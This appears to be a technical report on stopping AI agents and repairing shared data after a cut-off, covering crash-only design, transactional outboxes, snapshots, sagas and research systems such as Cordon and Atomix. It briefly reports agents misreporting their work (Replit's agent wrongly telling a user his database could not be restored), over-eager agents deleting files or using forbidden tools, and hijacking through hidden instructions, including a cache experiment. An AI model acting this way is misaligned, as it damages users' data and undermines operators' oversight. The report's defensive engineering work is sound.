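These results hold only if every tool has to check with SoundGate before it writes. The simplest way to arrange this is to put a wrapper around each tool. Khan's wrapper is only 22 lines of Python, but a programmer has to find every tool that writes, and in a large codebase that could take much longer than writing the wrapper. A scanning program can flag direct calls, but it misses tools that the code selects while running and calls inside other companies' libraries.

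If the programmer forgets a tool, it writes without permission and nobody is warned. Linux can prevent this by letting the tool's process connect only to SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to reach an outside service, which alerts the programmer. Khan tested this network restriction with all five Python frameworks. The restriction doesn't cover local files or memory shared with other programs, which need separate Linux restrictions.

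A tool restricted in this way can't reach the billing service even after SoundGate has released the charge, so a program on the gate's side has to send the request. That program could also keep a list of released writes that haven't been confirmed, which the operator needs before treating the run as stopped.

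## Can work be arranged so that a stop at any moment is safe?

A controlled stop waits for a safe point. The alternative is to arrange the work so that every point is safe. This is possible for data in stores that the agent's operator controls, where an immediate cut-off may lose some recent work but leaves no half-finished changes for other people to find. It is only partly possible for emails, payments and other actions on someone else's server. The operator can hold these back until the rest of the task is complete, but if the agent is stopped while sending one, the operator may not know whether it went through.

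### Crash-only software

Every program needs a way to recover from crashes, because no program can be made crash-proof. *Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) argues that a program with reliable recovery doesn't need a separate clean shutdown, which only adds code and therefore bugs. In this design, crashing a program is the only way to stop it, and it always starts by running its recovery.

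This design helps anyone who has to stop a faulty program, because the off switch is outside the program and so works whatever state the program is in. Candea and Fox's examples are SIGKILL and switching off a virtual machine. The recovery code also runs at every start instead of only in rare emergencies, so programmers should find bugs in it sooner.

Restarting a system by crashing it can be faster than shutting it down cleanly first. "Crash-Only Software" reports a casual comparison in which Windows XP took 61 seconds to restart with a clean shutdown and 48 seconds after a crash. A Linux system took 104 seconds with a clean shutdown and 75 after a crash. Neither system lost important data.

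Programmers often add clean shutdowns for the sake of speed in normal use. A file system runs faster if it keeps recent changes in memory and saves them later, but it then needs a warning before it stops. Crash-only software gives up some of that speed, and it has to meet several conditions:

- All important data is in dedicated stores, such as databases, which must themselves survive crashes and recover quickly.
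- Each part of the system sets a time limit when it calls another part, and copes if that part suddenly disappears.
- Each part holds its resources on a lease, which expires unless the part renews it.
- Each request contains everything needed to process it, including how long it stays valid and whether it is idempotent.

Candea and Fox's early prototype completed 78% more client requests under injected faults than a version that couldn't restart its parts in this way.

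### Do agents meet the conditions?

Candea and Fox limited their proposal to internet services that handle many short tasks, run in one data centre and belong to one organisation. Most requests also had to be idempotent, meaning that repeating one has no further effect. An agent's task can fall outside all of these limits, because it can last for hours, involve several companies' systems and include payments.

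Crash recovery also preserves all committed changes, including wrong ones. If the agent deleted the wrong customers and the deletion committed, those customers are still missing after the database recovers. Candea and Fox say their proposal doesn't handle data errors.

The harness is easier to make crash-only than the agent's effects. Its main weakness is the context, which may contain the only record of the agent's plan. Mraz and colleagues propose saving every model reply and tool result as it arrives. A restarted task can then reuse the saved replies up to the point of failure instead of asking the model again and getting different ones. Joshi's harness stopped more cleanly when killed than after a Ctrl-C, which is a small piece of evidence for the crash-only approach.

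For the agent's effects, the aim is to move as many as possible into stores that can recover.

### Small transactions that save progress

Small transactions limit the work that a kill discards, but they can leave a job partly done, as with the 600 migrated records. The agent can at least make that state easy to interpret by saving its progress in the same transaction as the data:

```
for each batch:
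    begin a transaction
    copy the next 100 records
    save the number of the last record copied
    save a list of any records set aside for later
    commit
```

Suppose someone kills the agent just after it sends the commit for batch seven. Once the old database session has ended, a replacement agent can find out whether the batch committed by reading the saved number, which is 700 if it did and 600 if it didn't.

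The agent could instead copy all 1,000 records in one transaction. Nobody would see a half-filled table, but killing the agent near the end would discard all the work. A long transaction that changes shared rows also keeps them locked until it ends, so everyone else who needs them has to wait.

### A private copy, merged in one step

An agent can work on a copy that nobody else uses and publish the result in a single action at the end. This is the method of writing to a temporary file and renaming it, applied to a whole task. If someone kills the agent before it publishes, nobody else is affected, and a replacement can continue with the copy or delete it.

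Git branches serve this purpose for code. For databases, Guo and colleagues name Neon and Dolt. Neon can branch a PostgreSQL database with little extra storage, because the branch shares all unchanged data with the original. Dolt offers Git-style branching and merging.

Other people keep changing the shared version, so a private copy falls further out of date the longer it exists. Git can detect that two people have edited the same lines, but not that two edits conflict in meaning. Mraz and colleagues give the example of one agent removing an unused definition while another adds code that uses it. The edits are in different files, so Git merges them without a warning and the program breaks.

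Mraz and colleagues also measured such conflicts. In one of their four coding tasks, agents removed an outdated argument from the web framework Django. Running the subtasks in parallel took about 40% less time than running them in sequence, but the agents broke one another's work. The planner then revised its plan so that conflicting subtasks ran in order. This version worked and was still 1.23 times as fast as the sequential one. These are averages over five runs of one task, so the exact figures may not carry over to other work.

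The practical remedy is to keep branches short-lived and, before merging, to check whether anything the agent relied on has changed.

### Snapshots before each step

A snapshot saves the state of the agent's environment so that someone can restore it later. Planarian, a system built by Guo and colleagues, lets the user, the harness or the agent request a snapshot between tool calls. It freezes the sandbox, saves the sandbox's files and running processes, records how far the agent has got through its sequence of requests to outside services, and then resumes the sandbox.

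Planarian can't take a snapshot of another company's database, so it makes the agent's changes reversible. If the agent deletes 50 rows, a proxy between the agent and the database sends a single transaction that saves the rows, deletes them and records which rows it touched. To roll back, Planarian stops the sandbox, undoes the database changes from last to first, then restores the files and processes.

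Guo and colleagues recorded agents at work and replayed the recordings with a snapshot after each tool call or database request. For comparison, they also tested full snapshots, which copy everything each time:

| Recorded tasks | Extra time with Planarian | Extra time with full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
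| 50 database tasks | 3% | Not tested |

The overhead is low partly because Planarian copies only what has changed and partly because it can take a snapshot while the model generates its next reply.

Before each snapshot, Planarian waits for running tool calls to finish, so a snapshot never contains half a call. If someone kills the agent in the middle of a call, the operator can return to the last snapshot and lose only the work since then. However, the proxy adds a change to its undo log only after the change has succeeded. If the proxy stops after the change succeeds but before logging it, the log will be missing that change. The old rows should still be saved in the database, but someone would have to find them. Guo and colleagues' evaluation doesn't include a kill in the middle of a call.

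Rolling back shared data can also erase other people's work. Suppose the agent changes a customer's phone number at 10:00 and a colleague corrects the same customer's address at 10:05. If Planarian restores the saved row at 10:10, the old address comes back with the old phone number. Planarian's guarantee assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent uses, which is false for shared state. Restoring a snapshot of the whole database would be worse, because it would erase every order made since the snapshot.

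Mraz and colleagues argue that a rollback should undo only the stopped task's own writes and any work that relied on them. To do this, the software has to record what every task reads and writes. As far as they know, no current system does so everywhere an agent keeps state. Until one does, snapshots are best suited to the agent's own sandbox and to data that only one agent changes.

Planarian's prototype can reverse only database changes made in SQL, the standard database language. It rejects remote requests that it can't reverse, so an agent can't send an email through it.

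### A queue for external actions

Nobody can unsend an email, so the harness can hold it in a queue, tell the model that the email is queued, and release it once the rest of the task has committed. If someone kills the agent before then, the email never goes out.

The best place for the queue is a table in the same database as the agent's other writes. The agent can then add the email in the same transaction as the data it refers to, and the database saves either both or neither. Developers call this a transactional outbox. A separate program reads the table and sends the emails.

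That program can also crash in the middle of sending. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that records each request it is about to send and saves the outcome afterwards. If it restarts and finds a request that went out but has no outcome, it marks the outcome as unknown. It may check for a receipt, if the provider offers one, but it never simply sends the request again. Some outcomes may remain unknown, but the operator has an exact list of the requests to check.

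A queue doesn't suit every action. An agent booking a trip may need the flight confirmed before it can book a hotel, so it can't leave the flight booking in a queue until the end of the task. A fraud warning is of little use if it waits two hours for the rest of the task to finish.

The queue can also make a stop ineffective. If the operator kills the agent because a charge is wrong, but the task has already committed, the sending program will still make the charge. A stop therefore has to pause the queue as well as the agent.

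### The migration rearranged

With these techniques, the company could have arranged its migration like this:

1. The agent copies the records in batches into a private table and saves its progress with each batch.
2. In one final transaction, the agent locks the old table, copies any records that have changed in the meantime, changes the setting, deletes the old rows and adds the 500-euro charge to a queue.
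3. A separate program sends the charge with an idempotency key.

Step 2 works only if the company moves the setting from the repository into the database and has its programs check it there each time they use the tables. The company would lose the repository's review process for that setting, but the setting would always match the data.

| Interruption in the original migration | What the same kill leaves now | Technique |
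|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 records in a table that colleagues query | 600 records in a table that nobody else uses | Private copy |
| No reply to the commit for batch seven | A saved number that shows whether it committed | Progress in the same transaction |
| A dozen postponed records listed only in the agent's context | A saved list of the dozen | Progress in the same transaction |
| Setting changed but old rows still there | Either the old arrangement or the new one | One final transaction |
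| No reply to the charge | One queue entry with an unknown outcome, which is safe to resend while its key is valid | Queue |

Restoring a database snapshot could also have removed the 600 records, but it would have erased every change customers had made since the snapshot was taken. If the two tables had to be in different databases, step 2 would need two-phase commit, and a kill could again leave both databases waiting for a decision to commit or roll back.

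### Cordon

Several research systems from 2026 build these techniques into the software between the agent and its tools, so that programmers don't have to arrange each task by hand. One of them, *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), treats a whole task as one transaction. It applies file changes to a private copy, called shadow state, and queues external actions. It also records which results the agent used to produce each change, so it can detect, for example, that a message was based on a file containing a password.

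A task may commit only if three conditions hold:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

T is the task, and Cₜ is the set of rules at that moment: what the user wants, what the agent may do, and the company's policies. E is the set of external actions, which must all still be in the queue. W and D are the file writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to reverse.

If someone kills only the agent, Cordon's own service can keep running and discard the private copy. If Cordon itself crashes, its next step depends on how far the task had got:

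| State at the crash | What Cordon does on restarting |
|---|---|
| Ready, with no record that a command ran | Aborts the task |
| Running commands, with only some results recorded | Leaves the task for a person to review |
| Checking the rules | Checks them again |
| Committing | Compares the files with a saved list, then finishes or rolls back |
| Committed or aborted | Deals only with unfinished external actions |

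A cut-off will often arrive while a command is running, and Cordon leaves that case to an operator. The damage should be small, because the command's file changes are still in the private copy. The operator also has to investigate any external action that was sent but has no recorded result, since Cordon won't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed.

Chen and colleagues tested rollback in 15 trials, using five scripted failures. Cordon took a median of 4 milliseconds to roll back, left no unwanted differences in the files, and let the task continue in all 15 trials. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences, and the task couldn't continue in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 trials but didn't restore file permissions. Each trial rolled back a completed bad step, so these results don't cover a kill at an arbitrary moment.

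Chen and colleagues mainly tested whether Cordon blocks harmful actions. An ordinary agent carried out the harmful action in all 45 test workflows. Existing defences blocked it in 14, and Cordon blocked it in all 45. They designed the workflows around the risks that Cordon targets, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other risks. When they approved every action that needed approval, the average task took 31 seconds with Cordon and 26 with the ordinary agent. On two standard benchmarks, the agent completed about as many tasks with Cordon as without it.

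Cordon protects only the tools that go through it. If a plugin changes data by another route, Cordon can't roll the change back.

### Atomix

Cordon concentrates on one agent's task. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, also deal with several agents that use the same data. Their system, Atomix, sorts each action by whether someone can reverse it:

- Atomix carries out reversible actions, such as a refundable hotel booking, at once and cancels them if the task fails.
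- It holds back actions that it can easily delay, such as writing a local file, until the task commits.
- It also holds back irreversible actions, such as sending an email, and gives the agent a notice that the action is in a queue.

When an agent has finished its part of the work, Atomix seals the transaction, so that nothing more can join it. The transaction may then have to wait for earlier work on the same data. Each transaction T has a number e(T), and each resource r, such as an order, has a marker called a frontier. T can commit when

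frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed

An order's frontier reaches 6 only when every lower-numbered transaction on that order has finished. Suppose transaction 5 is cancelling the order while transaction 6 is changing its delivery address. Transaction 6 has to wait. If the cancellation commits, transaction 6 has been working from outdated information, so Atomix aborts it and the agent tries again. A transaction on a different order doesn't wait for either.

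If an agent hangs, everyone who needs the same order has to wait until a time limit expires. Killing the agent does not end the wait, so the software that coordinates the agents must also abort the agent's transaction.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the protection for irreversible actions with 500 tasks that failed for various reasons, such as a tool error or a timeout. None of these tasks should have sent its message:

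| Method | Messages sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 of 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 of 500 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 of 500 |
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Atomix, with the message in the wrong category | 300 of 500 |

In a second set of 500 tasks that were meant to send a message, every method sent all 500. Two older methods also made no mistakes, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row of the table shows how much the results depend on the programmer who sorts the actions.

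In another test, agents handled customer service for a simulated shop, and each tool call had a 30% chance of going wrong. With Atomix, the agents completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving errors in the data. They completed 16 by restoring a checkpoint and trying again, and at most 2 with any of six other methods. Atomix helped most when a tool made its change but failed before confirming it. The same thing happens when a cut-off falls between a commit point and its confirmation.

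These tests made tools and tasks fail but left Atomix itself running. The prototype is a single program, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that it prevents all duplicates after a crash. If someone kills Atomix, the messages it was holding stay unsent, but hotel bookings it has already made remain until someone cancels them.

Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions either both happen or neither does. If it sends one payment and the second keeps failing, it can only stop and record which one went through. The operator then has to resolve the incomplete transaction.

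### Agentic Transaction

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) uses the idea of a transaction mainly to improve an agent's answers. Its data analysis system, ACID-Agent, works in cycles of exploring the data, running some code and checking the result. If the result passes, the system adds it to a workspace where it never overwrites earlier results. Otherwise, it discards the attempt and tries again.

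Sun and colleagues tested ACID-Agent on KramaBench, a set of 104 data analysis tasks. With the same language model, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% and Anthropic's Claude Code scored 64.0%, but ACID-Agent ran code more than twice as often. On one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts could affect later ones. An abandoned partial result can therefore mislead the same agent later, as well as other people.

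ACID-Agent is designed so that a kill should lose only the current cycle, since the earlier results are already in the workspace, but Sun and colleagues report no test of this. A "commit" in ACID-Agent also guarantees less than one in a database, because the system accepts a result based on error messages, another model's confidence and a model's review of the work, all of which can miss a mistake. Sun and colleagues say that a failed task's external effects should be rolled back or compensated, but their tests involve data analysis rather than payments or messages, so the operator would still have to deal with those.

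### Transactions offered by the services themselves

Cordon, Atomix and Planarian all run on the agent's side, so none of them can make another company's server undo a payment. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that only the services themselves can solve this. Mraz and colleagues agree, and argue that most services were designed for people, who make few requests and usually mean them. Agents try things out, send many requests at once and abandon some of them. Mraz and colleagues want services to offer five features:

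- The service accepts an identifier for the agent's task, passes it on to any other service it calls, and can reverse everything done under that identifier.
- Each write is either tentative until the agent confirms it, or comes with a way to compensate for it.
- An agent can make a write conditional on the data it read, so that the service refuses the write if the data has changed.
- Every operation has a label that states whether it only reads data, whether it is idempotent, and whether and how someone can reverse it.
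- Agents can cheaply create private branches of the service's data and merge them later, with a warning about conflicts.

Tentative writes would help most with a sudden stop. Shops already do something similar with card payments when they reserve an amount on a customer's card and collect it later. If someone killed the migration agent after it reserved the 500 euros but before it confirmed the charge, the reservation would eventually expire and the customer would pay nothing.

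It is hard to decide how long a tentative write should last. Agents can work for hours, so if a reservation expires after ten minutes, a slow agent may commit its database changes and then find that it can no longer collect the money. If the reservation lasts a week, a killed agent can tie up a customer's money for that long. Mraz and colleagues leave this question open. Two-phase commit has no such expiry, so it can leave a store in doubt for days.

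Mraz and colleagues present these features as a vision and have not built them. The labels are the closest to existing practice, because the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, already lets developers describe what their tools do. The other features would require much more work from service providers, who may see little reason to do it until enough of their customers use agents. Coding agents can use many of these features today because Git offers staging, atomic commits and easy rollback, but agents that schedule deliveries or pay invoices usually can't.

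## How is shared state repaired after a stop?

To repair shared data after a stop, someone first has to find out what the agent changed. A repair that starts too early can collide with a late write or repeat a payment that has already gone through. The safe order is:

1. Confirm that no more writes are arriving.
2. List every write the agent attempted.
3. Sort the writes into committed, not committed and unknown.
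4. Settle the unknown ones.
5. Decide for each write whether to complete the work, undo it or leave it in place.

Suppose a customer returns a coat that cost 80 euros. An agent has to add the coat to the shop's stock list, refund the customer through another company's payment service, email her a confirmation and close the ticket. An operator kills the agent just after it requests the refund.

### Making sure the writes have ended

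The shop can be certain about its own database. It raises the minimum run number to fence off the stopped run, and ends the agent's open sessions. It also pauses any queue of outgoing messages and makes sure the harness won't resume the task. In one fault that Joshi lists, a marker left by a crash remains after a deliberate stop, so the harness resumes the stopped work when it next starts.

The shop has no such control over the payment service. It can only wait until the service's maximum processing time has passed, if the provider publishes one. Meanwhile, it can list and sort the writes.

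### Logging each write before it starts

The list of attempted writes comes mainly from the harness's log, which is complete only if the harness records each write before carrying it out. If the harness issues a refund and then logs it, a kill between those two steps leaves the refund out of the log. Logging the refund first can at worst leave an entry for a refund that never went out, which someone can check.

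Card S1 in Joshi's catalogue requires the harness to log every call with side effects before the tool starts, and every result before showing it. When the harness restarts after a crash, it labels any call without a result "outcome unknown, check before repeating". This relies on the model to read the label and do the checking. Joshi also describes a stricter option, in which the harness accepts no new messages until a person has resolved the unknown outcome.

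Joshi marks these rules as tested, but only in Crewroom. There, "logged" means the harness has handed the entry to the operating system, so the entry survives a killed process but perhaps not a power cut. After a crash, the harness also labels some calls it never started as unknown, which is fairly harmless because it only leads to an unnecessary check.

The log lists tool calls, not individual writes. If one call ran a script that updated 400 rows, the log has only one entry for it. The shop should therefore compare the log with the data stores' own records, such as the payment service's list of refunds.

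It should also copy the log before restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes how such a rollback can erase the agent's only record of an external action while the action remains in effect. The agent may then repeat the action, and may also lose the identifier needed to cancel the original. For example, an agent that had just obtained an access key would request another after the rollback, and the old key could stay valid with nobody tracking it.

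### Sorting the writes

For the returned coat, the log gives this result:

| Write | Entry in the log | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Add the coat to the stock list | Request and confirmation | Committed |
| Refund 80 euros | Request only | Unknown |
| Email the customer | None | Not committed |
| Close the ticket | None | Not committed |

A write counts as committed if the store has confirmed it or has a record of it. It counts as not committed if the store rejected it or rolled it back, or if the harness logs every write before sending it and has no entry for this one. The status of any other write is unknown. The agent's account is not evidence. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told its user that he could not restore the database.

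### Settling unknown outcomes

What the shop can learn about the refund depends on what the payment service offers. Zhu and colleagues set out the kinds of evidence and their limits:

| What the service offers | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A final response | The service has finished with this request | Whether the result is still in place now |
| A query | Whether a refund is visible now | Whether an earlier request is still in progress |
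| A time limit for accepted requests | When an earlier request can no longer take effect | Whether it took effect before then |
| An idempotency key | Resending can't create a second refund | Nothing about duplicates, until the key expires |

Their method keeps a set of all the states that fit the evidence so far. After each action, it removes every state that would have produced a different reply:

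B′ = { f(s, a) : s ∈ B and obs(s, a) = o }

B is the set of possible states, a is the action (such as a query), and o is the actual reply. For each state s, obs(s, a) is the reply s would have produced, and f(s, a) is the state that follows.

The program may take an action only if the action adds no harm in any of the remaining states, however unlikely that state is. It uses probabilities only to choose among these safe actions.

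Suppose the payment service's list of refunds is always up to date, the service completes or drops every request within 10 minutes, and the agent sent no idempotency key:

| Time since the request | Refunds on the list | Possible states | Safe to resend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Not yet checked | Lost, completed or in progress | No |
| 2 minutes | None | Lost or in progress | No |
| 11 minutes | None | Lost | Yes |

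At 2 minutes, resending could pay the customer twice. With a valid key, the shop could resend immediately. Without a key or a time limit, resending is never safe just because the list is empty, so the program should hand the case to a person. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the handover include the original requests, the known effects, the remaining possibilities, the unfinished work and the actions still allowed.

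### How well does this method work?

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 37 simulated cases, such as a late payment or a partly completed batch. They compared a planner that looks several steps ahead with three simpler methods, including a fixed set of rules for when to query, wait and resend. Each of the four methods completed 28 cases with proof that the result was correct, handed over six and left three unresolved. Stopping immediately, without any recovery, gave a proven result in two cases, neither of which needed further work.

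The planner completed no more cases than the rules. It saved 4 of 192 units of simulated fees but took 9.5 seconds of total computing time, compared with 0.14 seconds for the rules. A team could reasonably start with the rules.

Language models did much worse on their own. In another test, two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, each chose the recovery steps for 29 cases. A safety check blocked harmful steps throughout. With only the evidence, the models completed 9 of 58 cases, and the check rejected 317 of their 399 proposed steps as unsafe. When they also had the planner's recommended next step, they completed 30 of 58.

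Larger models might do better, and the test did not compare the planner's advice with advice from the simpler rules. The programs also knew every way the simulated services could behave, including all possible delays. A real repair team would rarely know this much, so it would probably have to hand over more cases.

### Choosing between completing, undoing and leaving

The right repair depends on why the operator stopped the agent. If the only reason was server maintenance, the shop should complete the refund, the email and the ticket.

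If the operator stopped the agent because it was refunding the wrong customer, the shop has to decide what to do about each write separately. The coat is back on the shelf, so the stock entry should stay. The email should not go out. The shop should cancel the refund if the service allows it, but if the money has already arrived, the shop may have to ask the customer to return it.

### Completing the remaining work

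An agent that restarts the whole task may repeat the refund, while one that sees a refund on the list may conclude that the task is finished and never send the email. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Restart*, address this problem for tasks that pass from one model to another. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and send the receipt, and the handover comes after the payment but before the receipt. Their method has three stages:

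1. Before the new model proposes anything, a program works out from the request and the existing receipts what is already fixed and what is still to do. Here, the payment is fixed and the receipt still has to go out.
2. The new model proposes all the remaining steps at once, without yet changing any live data.
3. A program rejects the plan if it repeats a finished step or omits an open one. Otherwise, it carries out the plan and accepts each step as done only when the live service returns a matching receipt.

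Checking the whole plan in advance reveals missing steps. A program that checks one action at a time can block a second payment, but it can't detect that the model will never send the receipt.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks, with GPT-5.4-mini starting the tasks and the stronger GPT-5.5 finishing those that needed it. The pair scored 70.8% on average, at about a third of the cost of using GPT-5.5 for everything, which scored 69.6%. When GPT-5.5 took over from the same points without the three stages, the score was 58.9%.

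The weak point is the list of remaining work. In an audit, the program found 62 of the 68 remaining writes and missed six updates that the request only implied. Later checks caught four of these, but in the other two cases the system reported a task as complete when it wasn't.

These tests involved planned handovers, in which receipts showed what the first model had done. After a cut-off, the most recent receipt may be missing, so the team has to settle any unknown outcomes before using this method. The method also preserves the first model's choices, right or wrong, so it is a poor fit when an operator stopped the agent for making a bad choice.

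### Undoing work with sagas

Few agent systems can undo their work. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and found that only 27 offer any kind of rollback, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. Even the 27 may give too favourable a picture, because the count includes restoring the agent's memory and reversing a half-finished task as well as undoing an external action such as a payment, which the survey describes as rarer still.

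In 1987, database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long task into small transactions and gives each one a compensation, a new action that offsets its effects. If the task fails partway, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps, normally in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Suppose an agent is arranging a business trip:

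| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book the flight | Cancel the flight |
| 2 | Book the hotel | Cancel the hotel |
| 3 | Rent a car | Cancel the car |

The flight and hotel bookings succeed, but no car is available and the traveller can't go without one. The system has to cancel the hotel and then the flight. It sends the hotel cancellation and gets no reply.

The compensation is itself a write, so its outcome can also be unknown. The system can check the booking or, if the hotel accepts repeated cancellations of the same booking, send the request again. If the hotel replies that the deadline for free cancellation has passed, retrying won't help, and a person has to decide whether to pay the fee or keep the room.

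If the flight has nothing to do with the hotel booking, the system should cancel it without waiting for a decision about the hotel. If the two are part of a package, cancelling the flight could make the hotel more expensive, so the system should wait. Until someone resolves the hotel booking, the trip is neither booked nor fully cancelled. The system therefore needs to log compensations before it runs them, just as it logs the original writes.

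### Should a language model choose the compensation?

A saga's programmer writes the compensations in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) compares two recent systems that deal with this in different ways.

The older system, SagaLLM, has a language model plan the whole task. According to Perera and colleagues, a person approves the plan, and the model then turns it into a program in which every step has a compensation. If a step fails, the program runs the compensations in reverse order and the model makes a new plan. They object that the model picks both the compensation and its inputs, such as the booking number, and can get either wrong.

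The RAC system logs each tool call before it runs. If a call fails, RAC retries it or looks for an alternative. If neither works, it reverses the completed steps and reports to the agent what it has undone. Developers can specify which tool reverses another, for example that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight", either in the agent's settings or in the tool's description. If they haven't, RAC uses a language model to identify the reversing tool.

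Perera and colleagues tested both systems on three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention, and ran each task three times. The table gives the number of successful runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4:

| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
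| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

RAC did best overall, but the comparison has weaknesses. It used only three runs per task, Perera and colleagues built RAC themselves, and they had to modify SagaLLM because they could not get the published code to work. With GPT-5.4, RAC also failed all three runs of the flight task, the clearest test of undoing completed work.

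The results don't settle the dispute either, because a language model chose the compensations in most of RAC's tests. Perera and colleagues also ran seven tasks with compensations that people had specified. RAC completed every run whether people or the model chose the compensations, although another table in the paper gives a lower figure for one of the tasks when the model chose.

The tests show a danger in repeated planning. In an extra run without limits on the task with permanent failures, SagaLLM made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. In a real system, each could have been another write to shared data.

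Specifying the compensations in advance still seems better. A language model can suggest them, but a developer should check and test each one before the agent uses the tool. Checking and testing take little effort compared with repairing the damage from a wrong compensation.

RAC's published procedure leaves three gaps that matter after a stop:

- It retries errors that seem temporary without first checking whether the original call took effect, so it could repeat a payment.
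- If it finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. This is wrong for a tool that sends email.
- If one compensation fails, it ends the rollback and reports the error. In the trip example, a failed hotel cancellation would leave the flight booked as well.

### When other people have used the data

Other people can see each step of a saga as soon as it commits, and they may act on it before anyone undoes it. Suppose a shop has 10 lamps, and an agent mistakenly adds 30 to the stock list. Customers buy 12 before an operator stops the agent, so the list shows 28.

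Restoring the old value would set the list to 10 and hide the 12 sales. Subtracting the 30 lamps that the agent added gives −2, which is correct because the shop has sold two lamps it doesn't have. The shop can order two more or refund two customers, but neither returns the data to its earlier state.

Git's revert command adds a new commit that reverses an earlier one and leaves later work in place. Resetting the shared branch to an earlier commit would also remove the later work.

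The team also has to find out who relied on the wrong data. Perera and colleagues note that other agents may have already used a failed agent's data, which can make their actions invalid too. RAC builds a graph of the logged actions to undo dependent steps first, but its log can't show that a colleague read the stock list and promised a customer 20 lamps by phone.

If many people have relied on a change, the least harmful repair may be to leave it in place and correct its consequences. For instance, if an agent has sent customers the wrong delivery date, the shop can send a correction or try to meet the promised date.

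### Work that remains in the agent's memory

Even after a team repairs all the shared data, the same agent can cause problems if it continues and acts on cancelled work. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a complete rollback also has to cover the conversation, any long-term memory, and the model server's cache. They cite a finding that leftover cache data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

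The figure comes from *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026). When a model processes text, the server can save intermediate results in a key-value cache to avoid processing the same text again. If an application deletes cancelled work from the conversation but keeps using the old cache, the deleted text can still influence the model.

In Zhang and Yang's experiment, an agent had to send a sensitive document to an approved recipient. It first read text that named a different recipient. The application then rejected this part of the work and deleted it from the conversation. Zhang and Yang tested 63 combinations of seven models, three sources for the misleading text and three levels of forcefulness. In 25 of them, the model sent the document to the wrong recipient, although that name no longer appeared in the request.

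Rebuilding the cache from the remaining conversation prevented the error in all 63 cases. When Zhang and Yang kept the old cache but replaced the attacker's words in it with neutral ones, the error also disappeared, so the deleted words had caused it.

The 25 cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens in practice, because Zhang and Yang designed the misleading text and four of the models accounted for all the errors. The problem affects only systems that keep a session's cache after a rollback. Many servers reuse cached results only for text that is still in the request, which avoids the problem. Users of commercial models often can't tell which kind of system they are using.

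Long-term memory needs separate attention. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five memory systems and found that two returned a revoked record to the agent by default. Adding text that contradicted the old record didn't reliably help. Three of the systems stored both versions in all nine scenarios and never marked the old one as revoked. A team that wants an agent to forget a cancelled plan should therefore delete the entry and then query the memory to check that it is gone.

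The simplest way to avoid leftover work is to start a new agent session with an empty cache. But the new agent must know which writes are still in effect, or it may repeat them. For the returned coat, its instructions should state that the coat is in stock and the refund has gone through, and that the agent still has to send the email and close the ticket.

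## When is a cut-off right, and when a controlled stop?

An operator has to weigh the harm an agent could do during a controlled stop against the repairs a cut-off would require. If the agent is working normally and only needs to be stopped for a server update, a controlled stop has almost no downside. If an attacker is using the agent to delete customer records, even ten more seconds may be too long. In the many cases between these, the operator can often block new writes at once and let the current ones finish.

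### The case for an immediate cut-off

An agent can change several records a second, so every second of delay may add to the damage. Other people may also act on the wrong data before anyone corrects it. An operator who sees the agent deleting the wrong customer records has good reason to cut it off immediately rather than wait for a controlled stop.

A controlled stop blocks new tool calls, so the damage should slow. But a write already under way may be large, and the operator may not know what it will change.

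An attacker may also have taken over the agent through instructions hidden in text it read. A grace period then gives the attacker extra time. If the harness lets the model finish its turn, the attacker may get one more action out of it.

An attacker who takes over the model doesn't automatically control the harness. If the harness gives the model no further turn, the attacker can't use the model to request anything else. This protection fails if the agent can run commands on the same machine as the harness, because the attacker could then alter the harness too.

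A controlled stop may also never finish. A deadline limits the wait, but if the agent has to be cut off at the deadline, the company suffers the harm done during the wait and still has to repair the effects of the cut-off.

### The case for a controlled stop

Most stops are probably not emergencies. The security company Check Point distinguishes hijacked agents from over-eager ones, which it considers far more common, according to the Finnish trade magazine ETN. An over-eager agent may delete files or use a tool it shouldn't to finish its task when it meets an obstacle, with no attacker involved. Check Point recommends stopping a hijacked agent immediately and automatically, but guiding an over-eager one back to its task where possible.

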